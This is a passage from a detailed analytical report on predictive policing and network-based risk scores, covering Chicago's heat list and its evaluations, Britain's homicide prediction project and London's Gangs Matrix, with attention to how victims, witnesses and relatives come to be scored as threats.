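The paper does not break down the 68 false alarms, so it is unclear how many involved people who merely lived with a mule. The design makes that error possible because an address in this network has no features or date and only connects the accounts registered there. A wife, a lodger and a former tenant who never gave the bank a new address all have the same kind of link. Some of the 68 may also be real mules whom investigators missed. The researchers treated every account without a confirmed finding as innocent, and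 they warn that this trains the model to classify an undetected ring as normal.

There is less evidence about policing. *Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (Ribeiro, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) applied a graph neural network to data on political corruption, police intelligence and criminal finance, and found the use of machine learning on criminal networks "surprisingly scarce". *CrimeGAT* (Yang, 2023) proposed a version for predictive policing that learns to give some contacts more weight than others. It reported a precision of 0.84, but the tests used a smuggling network in the Indian Ocean and the leading families of Renaissance Florence, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a modern police force's files.

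### Adding the person's own record

Real systems usually add something about the person's own conduct, as the bank model does. In Koutra's formula it can go into the starting score, and in a classifier it is another column. In the six-person example, suppose the system adds 0.1 for each robbery arrest after it computes the scores from links. U's two arrests raise his score from 0 to 0.20, which puts him above the victim's sister but still below the victim, the witness and the man with the cannabis arrest. If each robbery arrest is worth 0.3, U scores 0.60 and ranks second, behind D. Either way, adding the person's own record doesn't remove the points that came from links.

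Those points depend on other people. Before D's conviction, everyone in the example had a score of 0. The conviction alone raised F's score to 0.50 and S's to 0.12, and neither had to do anything for that to happen. The other methods work the same way. Under Chicago's version 1.0, a man's score went up when somebody killed a person he had once been arrested with. In Shaabani and colleagues' classifier, it can go up when a former co-arrestee commits a robbery, and in the bank's network, it can go up when money starts to move through an account at the same address.

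A score can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the person's behaviour. Suppose an officer stops F's car and records a cousin in the passenger seat, a man with no other links and nothing against him. The averaging rule now includes the cousin as F's second neighbour, and F's score drops from 0.50 to 0.29. The cousin, who had no score before the stop, gets 0.14, more than the victim's sister.

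## How do victims, witnesses and relatives end up scored as threats?

A bystander can end up on a list of dangerous people in at least six ways. Some depend on how designers define the score, and others on how officers fill in and search the files. The known cases show that each can happen but not how often, because researchers have described these mechanisms better than they have counted the people affected.

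### One label for shooters and victims

Chicago's later model, which replaced the simple count of co-arrests, predicted whether a person would be "either a shooting victim or a shooter", according to the National Academies record. Counting victims as correct predictions makes a model look much better at finding dangerous people than it is.

Suppose the police score 100,000 people, of whom 500 will shoot somebody. A model trained to predict shooters finds half of them (250) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,500 (4,975). Its precision is 250 out of 5,225, or 4.8 per cent, which might well make an agency hesitate to use it.

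Now suppose another 1,500 people will get shot but never shoot anyone, and the designers decide to count flagging them as a success too. The new model flags half of them, half of the shooters and, again, 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Label: will shoot | Label: will shoot or get shot |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, will shoot | 250 | 250 |
| Flagged, will only get shot | 75 | 750 |
| Flagged, neither | 4,900 | 4,900 |
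| Total flagged | 5,225 | 5,900 |
| Apparent precision | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Share of flagged people who will shoot | 4.8% | 4.2% |

(The 75 in the first column assumes that the wrong flags fall evenly on everyone.)

Apparent precision more than triples, but the model flags the same number of shooters as before, and they make up a slightly smaller share of the list. The entire increase comes from flagging more future victims. Someone who will be shot but never shoot anyone has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged under the first label and a 1 in 2 chance under the second.

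This is not a problem if the list goes to people who offer help, but it becomes one when an officer takes the score as a warning about the person. Scott Mourtgos, of the Salt Lake City police, told the National Academies workshop that some departments give officers a "threat score" for someone they are about to meet, and that a high score may make an officer more likely to use force. If a department built such a score on the merged label above, three-quarters of the people it correctly flagged would be in danger themselves but pose no danger to others.

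### Past victimisation as an input

A model can also use someone's past victimisation as a predictor. Chicago's later model used incidents in which the person had suffered violence, as well as arrests and gang affiliation. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson objected at the workshop that being a victim is not evidence that someone has harmed anybody.

The input applies to every recorded victim, including people the police have never suspected of anything, although some victims are also offenders. It also depends on who reports the crime. If two men are robbed and only one reports it, the robbery can raise only his score.

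The effect is worse when combined with a merged label. Past victims may get high scores mainly because they are likely to suffer violence again, and anyone who sees only the score cannot tell that this is the reason.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

It can be hard for outsiders to find out what an agency does with victims' records, as a dispute over a British government project shows. In April 2025 the civil liberties charity Statewatch published documents about the Ministry of Justice's "Homicide Prediction Project", which began in January 2023. The ministry wanted to know whether police, prison and probation data could help predict who would kill.

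According to Statewatch, the ministry's agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people for whom there were safeguarding concerns. The ministry expected "health markers" for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to have "significant predictive power".

The Ministry of Justice (2023) gave a narrower account in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, its reply to a request for information. It wrote that everyone in the study had at least one conviction from before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and that it had acquired police data only on those people. It said the work was "for research purposes only" and that nobody would use the assessments to make decisions about individuals.

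Both accounts could be right. A convicted person can also have been a victim, a witness or a missing person, and their police file may show it. In that case the ministry may have considered whether a convicted person's past victimisation was a sign of danger, without studying anyone merely because they had been a victim. The size of the dataset doesn't settle the matter, because the final study covered 274,811 people, which is within the range in the agreement. The range may therefore describe the people the ministry meant to study.

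Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues published the results on 16 December 2025 in *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. Their model predicted whether someone would be convicted of homicide or other serious violence within nine years, so unlike Chicago's model, it did not count someone getting shot as a correct prediction. They also left out data that police had collected by address, such as domestic callouts, partly for ethical reasons. A callout record could have linked everyone in the home to the violence, including the person who rang for help.

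Two police forces supplied data, including dropped charges and incidents that led to no charge, but it covered fewer than 9 per cent of the people in the study. Setchi and colleagues found no evidence that this data significantly improved the ministry's predictions, but said they had too little data to test many of their hypotheses. The result is therefore only weak evidence that police files add nothing, but it doesn't support sharing such sensitive records on the grounds that they improve predictions.

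The project therefore entered 2026 as a finished study with no working tool, though one may still follow. Desmarais (2025), in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?*, reported that the ministry had promised, in its data protection assessment, a final report with some reflection on putting the work into operation. Setchi and colleagues suggest that police forces could build their own predictors of serious violence, with safeguards against bias, for people with at least one conviction.

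### When a report becomes a link

A crime report normally records who did what. The table of pairs that analysts build from it may not. Suppose a report names two suspects, one victim and two witnesses, and the software links everyone in the report to everyone else. That makes ten pairs:

- one joins the two suspects
- six join a suspect to the victim or a witness
- three join the victim and the witnesses to each other

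If the table has no column for role, a program that counts links will treat all ten links alike, although nine of them involve a bystander. Similarly, the UK's data protection regulator found that London's gang list did not clearly separate victims from offenders.

A record of police interest in someone can also be treated as a sign of guilt. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) draws on two and a half years of interviews and observation in the Los Angeles Police Department. One detective described a national system that shows how many times other officers have looked up a name. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," the detective said, reasoning that people who do nothing wrong don't get looked up very often.

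The number of times police look someone up does not show why they did it. Officers may look up a witness before a trial, or look up a woman a dozen times because her former husband keeps breaking a court order. A detective who sees only the total could mistake her for a frequent suspect.

Witnessing a traffic accident could also set off an alert in the Los Angeles software, made by the data company Palantir, just as a police stop or a number-plate reading could. In that case the file does record that the person was a witness, but the alert can still bring them to an officer's attention.

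### Relatives and people at the same address

A family tie or shared address is poor evidence about a person's own conduct, even if it has some predictive value. People can't stop being related to someone the way they can usually stop seeing a friend who gets into trouble, and many can't easily afford to move out of a shared home.

Brayne's fieldwork gives the clearest account of people whom the police recorded only through such links. The software drew webs of relatives, partners and housemates that included people who had had no contact with the criminal justice system, although police and Palantir employees often told Brayne that nobody was "in the system" without some. Brayne obtained a real web from an officer and had a Palantir employee redraw it with false names. At its centre is "Guy Cross", a man with a high points score.

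The department was also looking for more sources of such links. It already used addresses from utility bills, and staff said they were working on adding names, addresses and phone numbers from pizza chains' call records. Those records could then have linked a woman to her boyfriend because she had ordered a pizza to his flat.

A person can appear in a diagram without having a score, and the Los Angeles points scheme did not add points for having a brother in it. But Brayne argues that once people are in the database, the police are more likely to identify them as suspicious, correctly or not, because a search can only find people whose names are there.

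Some scoring tools count family directly. COMPAS, a widely used American tool for predicting reoffending, is one of very few that include a parent's criminal history, according to Setchi and colleagues. Two people with identical records can therefore get different scores because of what their parents did, which neither of them can change.

### Stops that lead to more stops

In Los Angeles, the bulletins about the people with the most points came with instructions to find, stop and interview them. Each stop added a point, so five stops for jaywalking counted as much as a history of violent crime.

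Suppose two men each have ten points, five for an old handgun arrest and five for being on parole. Officers stop one of them once a week and leave the other alone. After ten weeks, the first man has 20 points and the second still has ten, although neither has done anything more serious than jaywalking in that time. The first man is more likely to appear on the next bulletin.

The stops also create links, because the more often officers stop a man on the list, the more of his passengers, cousins and neighbours they record with him. This was partly intentional. One captain told Brayne there was an incentive simply to "get them in the system", so that officers could connect later information to them.

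This loop can make a list look accurate. If a department checks its list by counting how many people on it later come into contact with the police, the count will be high because officers have gone looking for them.

Officers had long concentrated on people they already suspected, and Brayne considers the points scheme largely a numerical version of that habit. One difference is that an officer can see a total of 20 without knowing that half came from other officers' stops.

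### Contacts of contacts

If everyone has ten contacts and no one can be reached by two routes, a search that starts with one suspect finds ten people at the first step, 90 more at the second and 810 more at the third. Searches of real networks grow more slowly because friends tend to know each other, but they can still grow fast, as in the Manchester gang study.

The diagram of "Guy Cross" extended only one step, but the Los Angeles software let users add as many steps as they had data for and join one person's network to another's. Nothing in Brayne's account suggests that officers routinely did either.

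A search can narrow the group of people police consider as well as widen it. After copper-wire thefts at three sites, Los Angeles police searched the system for number plates that cameras had recorded near all three at about the right times, and found the car involved. Most people who had driven past one site would not have matched. A search for everyone connected to a suspect does not exclude people in this way.

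Police are also gaining access to larger sets of contacts. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools, being developed with Palantir, that will let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data. A single phone can hold hundreds of contacts, including the owner's dentist and children's school.

### How links stand in for race and poverty

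A model can treat racial groups differently without any information about race, because people tend to live near and befriend people like themselves. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 10,000 residents, 200 of whom commit a violent offence. Police patrol South more heavily, so they record 100 of the offenders there and 25 in North.

Everyone has 20 friends. If friendship is segregated, 18 of them live in the same neighbourhood and two in the other. If it is mixed, ten live in each. A model that scores people by their links to recorded offenders would then find:

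| Friendship | Links per 1,000 people in North | Links per 1,000 people in South |
|---|---|---|
| Segregated | 65 | 185 |
| Mixed | 125 | 125 |

When friendships are segregated by neighbourhood, people in South have nearly three times as many links to recorded offenders as people in the other neighbourhood, although the two are equally violent. The uneven patrols have raised the scores of people the police never stopped. When friendships are mixed, the patrols still affect who has a record, but the number of links no longer differs between the neighbourhoods.

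If South is mostly Black and poor, and North is mostly white and well off, the scores will differ by race and income. Deleting the race column changes none of the numbers in the table. The researchers who built the classifier for Chicago gang arrests left out race and ethnicity, but they kept the links and the places of arrest. (If South really were more violent, the table could look much the same, so the scores alone cannot show whether the cause is patrols or violence.)

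Housing can have a similar effect. Someone who has rented six rooms in six years may share address records with dozens of strangers, while someone who has owned a house for 20 years may share one only with family. If the software matches people by building, it links hundreds of households in a tower block but doesn't link neighbours in detached houses.

Brayne argues that people in poor neighbourhoods and from minorities are more likely to be in police files, and so their relatives and friends are too. Los Angeles ran its points scheme in a low-income area and put number-plate cameras where recorded crime was higher. Brayne allows that fuller data could make officers rely less on stereotypes, but one case shows how officers can still use a stereotype to decide which link matters. Someone left a body near a tourist attraction, where a camera recorded three cars at about the right time. They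 were from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a mostly Latino and Black city near Los Angeles. Police assumed that the Compton car was the most likely to be involved and looked up its owner, who was in a gang database. The search led to evidence and an arrest, so the assumption may have been correct, but all three drivers had the same link to the scene and police chose between them by where they came from.

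Avon and Somerset police, in south-west England, used software that scored about 250,000 people a day on their risk of committing or suffering a crime. Pearson, Bjerg Jensen and Adey (2024) used public documents to trace where the data came from, and concluded in *Pred-Pol-Pov* that the data points were proxies for poverty. The same force and Bristol's council ran a database that held residents' housing status, mental health records and enrolment in parenting courses, as Wilding and Burgess reported in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. A family that owns its home and pays for private counselling would probably leave fewer such records. Pearson and colleagues traced the data but did not test the scores, so their work explains how poverty could raise a person's score, but not by how much.

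## What did the evaluations of Chicago's list find?

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which officers called the "heat list", got much closer scrutiny than Avon and Somerset's scores. RAND researchers followed the first people on it for a year, outsiders analysed the scores after the city released them, and the city's inspector general reviewed the programme as it closed.

These evaluations covered different models. The Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, with help from $3.8 million in federal grants to the police, and the role of links between people changed considerably across them.

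| Version | In use | What the score used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot, from March 2013 | Co-arrest links to people who later became homicide victims |
| 2 to 4 | Between the pilot and 2016 | Co-arrests with people involved in shootings still counted in version 3, according to its training material |
| 5 | By August 2016 | Times shot, times assaulted, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, age at latest arrest, recent trend in crime incidents, gang affiliation |
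| 6 (renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model) | January to November 2019 | As version 5, without drug arrests or gang affiliation |

### The pilot

On 26 March 2013, police headquarters put 426 people on the list and left the commanders of the city's 22 districts to decide what to do about them. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone with the maximum score, but headquarters staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence information.

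The commanders got very little instruction. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. Senior officers gave guidance in only nine, and some of it was about finding ways to detain listed people for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences and releasing them at once.

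Seven districts sent officers to find the people on their lists, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they noticed a listed person, especially one acting suspiciously, and the other five did some of both. Only one district ran formal visits with an offer of social services, and those visits reached fewer than 5 per cent of the people listed. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether any of this amounted to a prevention strategy. The spreadsheet of names did not change during the year, according to Hollywood's slides for the National Academies workshop.

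The district with the formal visits was probably Austin, on the West Side, where a Chicago Tribune reporter followed up some of the addresses. *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013) reports that several listed people lived elsewhere or were locked up. The reporter also spoke to a 17-year-old girl on the list who said she had one arrest, as a juvenile, for "mob action".

Another person on the list was Jacobi Herring, aged 21, whose few arrests were mostly for trespassing and gang loitering. Four people once arrested with Herring were also listed, and a fifth had died in a shooting that March. Herring was shot dead in August 2013 on the way home from a party in the South Chicago neighbourhood. The prediction was right, but by then police had contacted listed people only in Austin, another neighbourhood.

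### Did the list prevent shootings?

The department would not assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues needed a comparison group of similar people who were not on it. Headquarters had unintentionally created one by ranking people within each district. A score that put someone in the top 20 of a quiet district might not do so in a violent one, so many people with high scores never made the list.

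The researchers started with 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one first- or second-degree link to a homicide victim. They weighted each person by how closely he or she resembled the people on the list in age, sex, race, arrests, past victimisation, police contact and risk score. This produced a comparison group equivalent to 273 people. The listed group still had higher risk scores and more second-degree links, so the researchers also adjusted for those differences.

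The table shows the results after a year. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the list had no effect.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, listed against unlisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
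| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list made no detectable difference to whether people were shot or killed, but the numbers were too small to rule out an effect. The study's margin of error for the odds of becoming a shooting victim runs from a cut of about 60 per cent to a rise of about 75 per cent.

Homicides across the city fell by about four a month, from an average of 38, when the pilot began. But the decline had started before the list existed. When the researchers repeated the calculation with invented start dates, they found a similar or larger drop for every month back to October 2012.

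The pilot probably could not have changed the citywide homicide figure much. Chicago had 405 homicide victims in the year after the list came out, and only three of them were on it. Another 64 were linked to an earlier victim but not listed, 253 had an arrest record but no such link, and 85 had no record at all. Protecting everyone on the list would have saved three of the 405, plus anyone whom listed people went on to kill. Listing all 17,754 people in the comparison pool would have covered another 64 victims, along with about 17,690 people who were not killed.

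Version 1 was somewhat informative as a ranking. Of the people it listed, 0.7 per cent became homicide victims within the year, about twice the rate for the other people with links and 233 times the rate for Chicagoans with no criminal record. Even so, more than 99 in every 100 listed people were not killed.

### Nine arrests against five

The higher rate of arrests for shootings attracted the most attention. *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016), published in Fortune, reported that the list had only helped target people for arrest. The evidence for that is thin, because police arrested only nine listed people for a shooting during the year, compared with five in the matched group.

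If 2.88 is the right ratio, about six of the nine arrests would not have happened without the list. But the study's margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Nine is less than twice five, so some of the 2.88 comes from the extra adjustment for scores and links. The researchers also tested five outcomes (the fifth was a combined measure), which makes it more likely that one of them would look significant by chance.

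If the difference in shooting arrests is real, closer police attention accounted for almost none of it. Listed people were 50 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have at least one contact card, the form an officer fills in after a stop, and 39 per cent more likely to have any recorded dealings with the police. But they were not significantly more likely to be arrested for crime in general.

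Another possibility is that the list led people to commit shootings. Saunders and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They tried to check whether the shootings came before or after the list, but the files gave a date for only five of the nine. Four of those five came after the list.

The police department offered a different explanation, which was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have helped solve cases and "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". That would be a benefit if the right people were arrested, but the study counted arrests, not convictions.

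It would also be an odd use of version 1, because a detective who started with the list was starting with the model's predicted victims. Some of them may have been sensible suspects, since the people on the list had long arrest records and a dead man's friend may want revenge, but a friend who was only grieving would have had the same score.

Another explanation has little to do with links. Headquarters used its own intelligence to decide who went on the list. If staff added men they already suspected of shootings, those men were more likely to be arrested whether or not they were listed, and the researchers could not match for suspicions that weren't in the data. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because unlisted people with high scores tended to come from districts with many high-scoring people. The study therefore gives some reason to think that being on the list led to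 arrests, but it does not show that the links did.

Superintendent Eddie Johnson denied in 2016 that police were using the list to target people for arrest, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In the same report, Saunders said that officers in the field got little training in "how to use this list and what it means".

The model did not separate people who were a threat to others from people who were only at risk themselves. Saunders and colleagues found that this caused problems in practice, because the two groups need different treatment.

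### Robert McDaniel

The best-known person on the list is Robert McDaniel, who was 22 when the Austin district's commander, Barbara West, came to his home in July 2013. According to *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence*, West knew that McDaniel's best friend had been murdered the year before and warned McDaniel that he could be killed too. The visit was cordial, and a criminal justice specialist who came with West offered help with jobs and social services. West also warned McDaniel that he would face the consequences if he committed any more crimes.

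McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. The Tribune thought he was probably listed because he and the friend had once been arrested together over marijuana. That fits version 1, which counted such links. Police told the newspaper that they also weighed people's criminal records, parole status and weapons arrests. The model that Saunders and colleagues describe used none of these, though reviewers at headquarters may have considered them.

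The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) describes what happened next, mostly in McDaniel's own words. McDaniel says that neighbours saw the police leave without arresting anyone and suspected he was an informer, and that people later shot him twice because of this suspicion. Some parts of the story are better supported than others.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Police visited him because he was on the list | The Tribune interviewed him within weeks, and also interviewed the specialist who went with West |
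| He feared that neighbours would think he was an informer | He told the Tribune so in August 2013, before either shooting |
| Police then followed him about and searched the shop where he worked | His account; the department declined to comment |
| A man in a car shot him in the knee, some time after a documentary crew had filmed him | His account and his scars; he does not remember the date, and The Verge could not confirm it from police records |
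| Two people shot him in an alley on 13 August 2020 | Surveillance video |
| Both attacks happened because people thought he was an informer | His inference, based partly on what he says an associate of the first gunman told him |

McDaniel described the informer problem in the Tribune interview before he was shot, so he did not come up with it afterwards to explain the shootings, but the interview can't show why anyone fired. He says he knows who carried out the second attack but will not tell the police, so no investigation has tested his explanation. He also lived in a dangerous area, Austin, which covers about 3 per cent of Chicago and had 72 of the 775 homicides that the Chicago Sun-Times counted in 2020.

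The two articles differ on his record. The Verge describes it as free of violence, with arrests only for marijuana and street gambling, but the Tribune also lists an arrest for domestic battery. That arrest doesn't establish guilt, and version 1 would have ignored it anyway. Still, it makes him a less clear example of a man with nothing against him than later retellings suggest.

If McDaniel is right, the visit helped bring about what the model had predicted, and a check of the model's accuracy would still have counted him as a correct prediction. That is a serious problem for a list that police act on openly, though Saunders and colleagues found no sign in the pilot as a whole that listed people were shot more often than similar unlisted people.

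### The department's reply

Five days after the journal published the RAND study, the police department responded in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It pointed out, as the researchers had, that the study did not test the prediction model itself. It also called the findings out of date because it was by then using version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate as version 1.

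According to the department, the Illinois researchers had found that a person's own recent history predicted risk much better than their associates did. The strongest predictors were how often the person had been shot or attacked and how often police had arrested them for violence or weapons. Version 5 therefore no longer counted co-arrests.

Version 5 dropped the points for knowing a victim, so a man's score would no longer rise because somebody killed his friend. That answers part of the objection to guilt by association, but in their place version 5 added points for having been a victim himself.

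Other parts of the reply are less convincing. It presents the RAND study as an evaluation of Custom Notifications, the department's home visits, although hardly anyone in the study had received one. It also refers to "repeated quantitative evaluations" of the model's accuracy. The inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, so these evaluations were presumably the Illinois researchers' own tests.

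Those tests may have been right. The university reported that 29 per cent of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, a far better result than the pilot's, but that figure included people who were themselves shot.

### What the released scores showed

In May 2017, after a legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times, the city published the version 5 scores without names. The file, the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, covers arrest data from August 2012 to July 2016 and gives each person a score from 0 to 500. The formula stayed secret, so outsiders had to infer it from the scores.

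Evaluators first had to establish who was now on "the list". Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the technology policy group Upturn, counted 398,684 people in the file. A police spokesman had said that people "only really come on our radar" at a score of 250 or above, and Posadas found that 287,404 people met that standard, or about 24 for every officer in the department.

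This confusion makes some of the police's statistics hard to interpret. A commentary in the AI Incident Database (2016) repeats a police claim that three out of four people shot in Chicago that year were on a list of more than 1,000 names. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence in 2016. The police figure might be right if "the list" meant everyone with a score, but that was nearly 400,000 people, too many for officers to use the list to decide whom to help.

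Both analyses found that age mattered most. Posadas estimated that it accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in scores. The New York Times found that scores fell by about 40 points for each decade of age. Nobody over 30 had a score of 480 or more.

The score used a person's age at their latest arrest, so getting older without being arrested again did not lower that part of it. That part stayed the same until four years after the arrest, when the person was supposed to drop out of the calculation.

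Having been a victim affected a person's score more than any factor except age. The New York Times found that being shot or assaulted raised a score much more than arrests for domestic violence, weapons or drugs did, and that gang affiliation barely affected it. Posadas cites a Sun-Times finding that only 22 per cent of the people with the maximum score were the repeat offenders whom the mayor and the superintendent had blamed for the violence.

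The scores did track risk. More than a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But the data ran to July of that year, so someone shot in April could have a higher score because of the shooting it appeared to predict. The New York Times estimated that being shot would add about 20 points to the score of a man who started at 460, but it thought this effect was too small to change its conclusion. A proper test would use only scores calculated before the shootings.

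The inspector general found that the police scored only people with at least one arrest in the previous four years, and age at latest arrest was one of the inputs. Posadas's report that 133,474 people in the file, a third of those scored, had never been arrested is therefore probably mistaken. The public file may not have shown every arrest.

### The inspector general's review

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers versions 5 and 6 of the list. It reports that 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Any arrest, even for speeding, was enough for a person to have a score. Gunshot victims with no arrests could not be scored, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. This kept people with no arrests from being scored, but it also excluded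 victims who might have wanted help.

The models counted an arrest as though the person had committed the offence, even if prosecutors dropped a weapons charge or a court acquitted them. The inspector general pointed out that separating arrests from convictions would have lowered or removed some people's scores.

The inspector general found that the police had not updated anyone's score between August 2016 and January 2019, although Posadas had understood that they recalculated the scores every day. A man who had gone more than four years without an arrest kept his score, and a man first arrested in 2017 didn't have one. A small share of people also had records that were plainly wrong, with crimes dated after the person's death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

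The scores had spread well beyond the home visits, and every officer could look them up. The inspector general found them in the written narratives of arrest reports from March 2015 onwards, even though Posadas had reported that officers were under orders to leave them out of police reports. Scores also reached people outside the department, although senior police staff said that no outside agency had access. The county sheriff had an agreement to receive them, prosecutors sometimes got them with defendants' records, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether the people in the previous day's shootings had a score.

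The Verge reported that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told state senators in 2018 that immigration officials also used the list. The inspector general's list of recipients does not include immigration officials, but any agency that could read arrest reports could have seen the scores.

District commanders were also allowed to use a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. A person who received a home visit because of a score could face harsher charges at the next arrest, even with no convictions. This is hard to reconcile with the Chicago Police Department's description of version 6, which says the model enters into enforcement decisions "under no circumstance". The orders for the prosecution programme still referred to the older scores in August 2019, seven months after version 6 replaced them.

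Many officers did not know what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members. A different commander had told The Verge in 2014, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." In the department's own data, 16.3 per cent of people with a score were confirmed gang members. Counting associates would raise that figure, but it seems unlikely to reach 95 per cent.

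Training had done little to correct this. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and still listed co-arrests as a factor in the score. Two commanders interviewed by the inspector general's staff knew of no formal training. An officer could therefore take a high score as a sign of dangerous associates when it came mostly from the person being young and having been shot.

### Links in the last version

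Version 6 replaced the scores with five tiers. The department estimated that people in the top tier had a 27 to 35 per cent chance of being a victim or an arrestee in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. By that estimate, 65 to 73 per cent of them would be neither.

Co-arrests were not among the model's six listed inputs, but Hollywood's slides for the National Academies describe a further step that adjusted scores so that people with many co-arrest links had similar ones. This resembles score propagation because one person's record can change another's score. The Chicago Police Department did not mention the step on its page about the model, though its published spreadsheet showed how often each person's co-arrestees had been involved in shootings. If the slides are right, association had come back into the calculation after version 5 dropped it.

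Hollywood judged the models "operationally unsuitable". People are at risk of being shot for very different reasons, and a score does not show which ones apply. Danger from a feud can also come and go in days, but the police ran the models months or years apart.

The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. That August it had still not obtained the algorithm from the university, so it could not have run the model alone. The inspector general advised it to delete the scores from its databases and make sure outside agencies could no longer see them. Officers continued the home visits but chose people by other means, and the rule on harsher charges still applied to the people they visited.

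## What did reviews of the London and New York gang lists find?

Police in London and New York compiled their gang lists from intelligence, not from a model trained on links between people, although London police also scored the people on their list. The lists are relevant to guilt by association because officers added people for belonging to a group, whether or not those people had committed violence.

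### How people got onto London's list

The Metropolitan Police started the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, the year after riots in London. Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own list, and the force combined them into one citywide list. That list peaked at 3,881 people in August 2017, according to the Mayor of London. Three-quarters of them were under 25, and 80 per cent were Black.

The Metropolitan Police say that officers could add people to the Gangs Matrix only if reliable intelligence from more than one source identified them as gang members. The intelligence could come from the police, other agencies or the community. The force defined a gang as a fairly lasting, mainly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group, are seen that way by others, and engage in crime and violence. Because this definition describes the group's conduct, someone could count as a member without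 a record of any offence. Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Metropolitan Police to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* confirms that people could be listed without such a record.

Officers scored each person on the list using evidence of violence and weapons offences, intelligence about access to weapons, and intelligence that the person was involved in gang violence or at risk from it. The score put each person in a red, amber or green band, which represented either the harm an offender posed or the danger a victim faced. The band did not show whether someone was likely to stab a person or to be stabbed. Chicago's merged label had the same problem.

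### Victims on the list

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. Amnesty published its own report, *Trapped in the Matrix*, in May 2018. It found that about 40 per cent of the people on the list had a risk score of zero, meaning that the police had no charges or intelligence linking them to violence in the past two years. (The zero score was meant for gang affiliates who had not been drawn into violence, so it was not in itself a sign of error.)

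In November 2018 the Commissioner issued an enforcement notice, a legal order to put the breaches right. The police had asked for six months to respond to a preliminary version instead, but the Commissioner refused because the breaches were so serious. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the main findings, including two ways in which a victim could end up looking like a gang member:

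- At least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang associations, and recorded them that way.
- The list's own guidance told officers to treat being a victim of gang violence as part of a person's "crime history" when they worked out the score.

Suppose a gang robs a boy twice. An officer could conclude that he belongs to a rival gang, add him to the list and count both robberies towards his score. According to the notice, the list did not properly record when someone was on it only or mainly as a victim, so a housing officer who received it could not have known that the boy was the victim of the robberies.

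The Commissioner accepted that some of these victims may have been in gangs, but found that officers could not assume that all of them were. This is unusually direct evidence that an agency turned victims into suspects, because it comes from the Commissioner's review of the force's own guidance and practice. The published findings do not include the number of people affected.

Later figures suggest that it was not how most people got onto the list. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, analysed which characteristics went with being listed between January 2019 and February 2021:

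| Characteristic | Likelihood of being listed |
|---|---|
| Previously suspected of robbery | 4.8 times higher |
| Offends in groups | 4.2 times higher |
| Previously suspected of murder | 2.3 times higher |
| Black | 1.9 times higher |
| Victim of the most serious violence | 5.7 times lower |
| Victim of robbery | 8.3 times lower |

A person's own alleged offences were therefore the best predictor of being listed. "Offends in groups" combines an alleged offence with a link to other people, so it is hard to tell how much the link counted on its own. The low figures for victims could miss a small group of repeat victims whom officers had listed, because most people who are robbed in London have nothing to do with gangs and would far outnumber that group. The data also come from after the notice, when the force had already been ordered to separate victims from offenders. The model explained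 only about 30 per cent of the variation in who was listed.

### Informal lists and sharing

Taking someone off the list did not always end the monitoring. In some boroughs, officers removed people from the list but kept their names on informal lists of "gang associates", stored on an officer's own drive. The rules set no limit on how long the force could keep a person's details.

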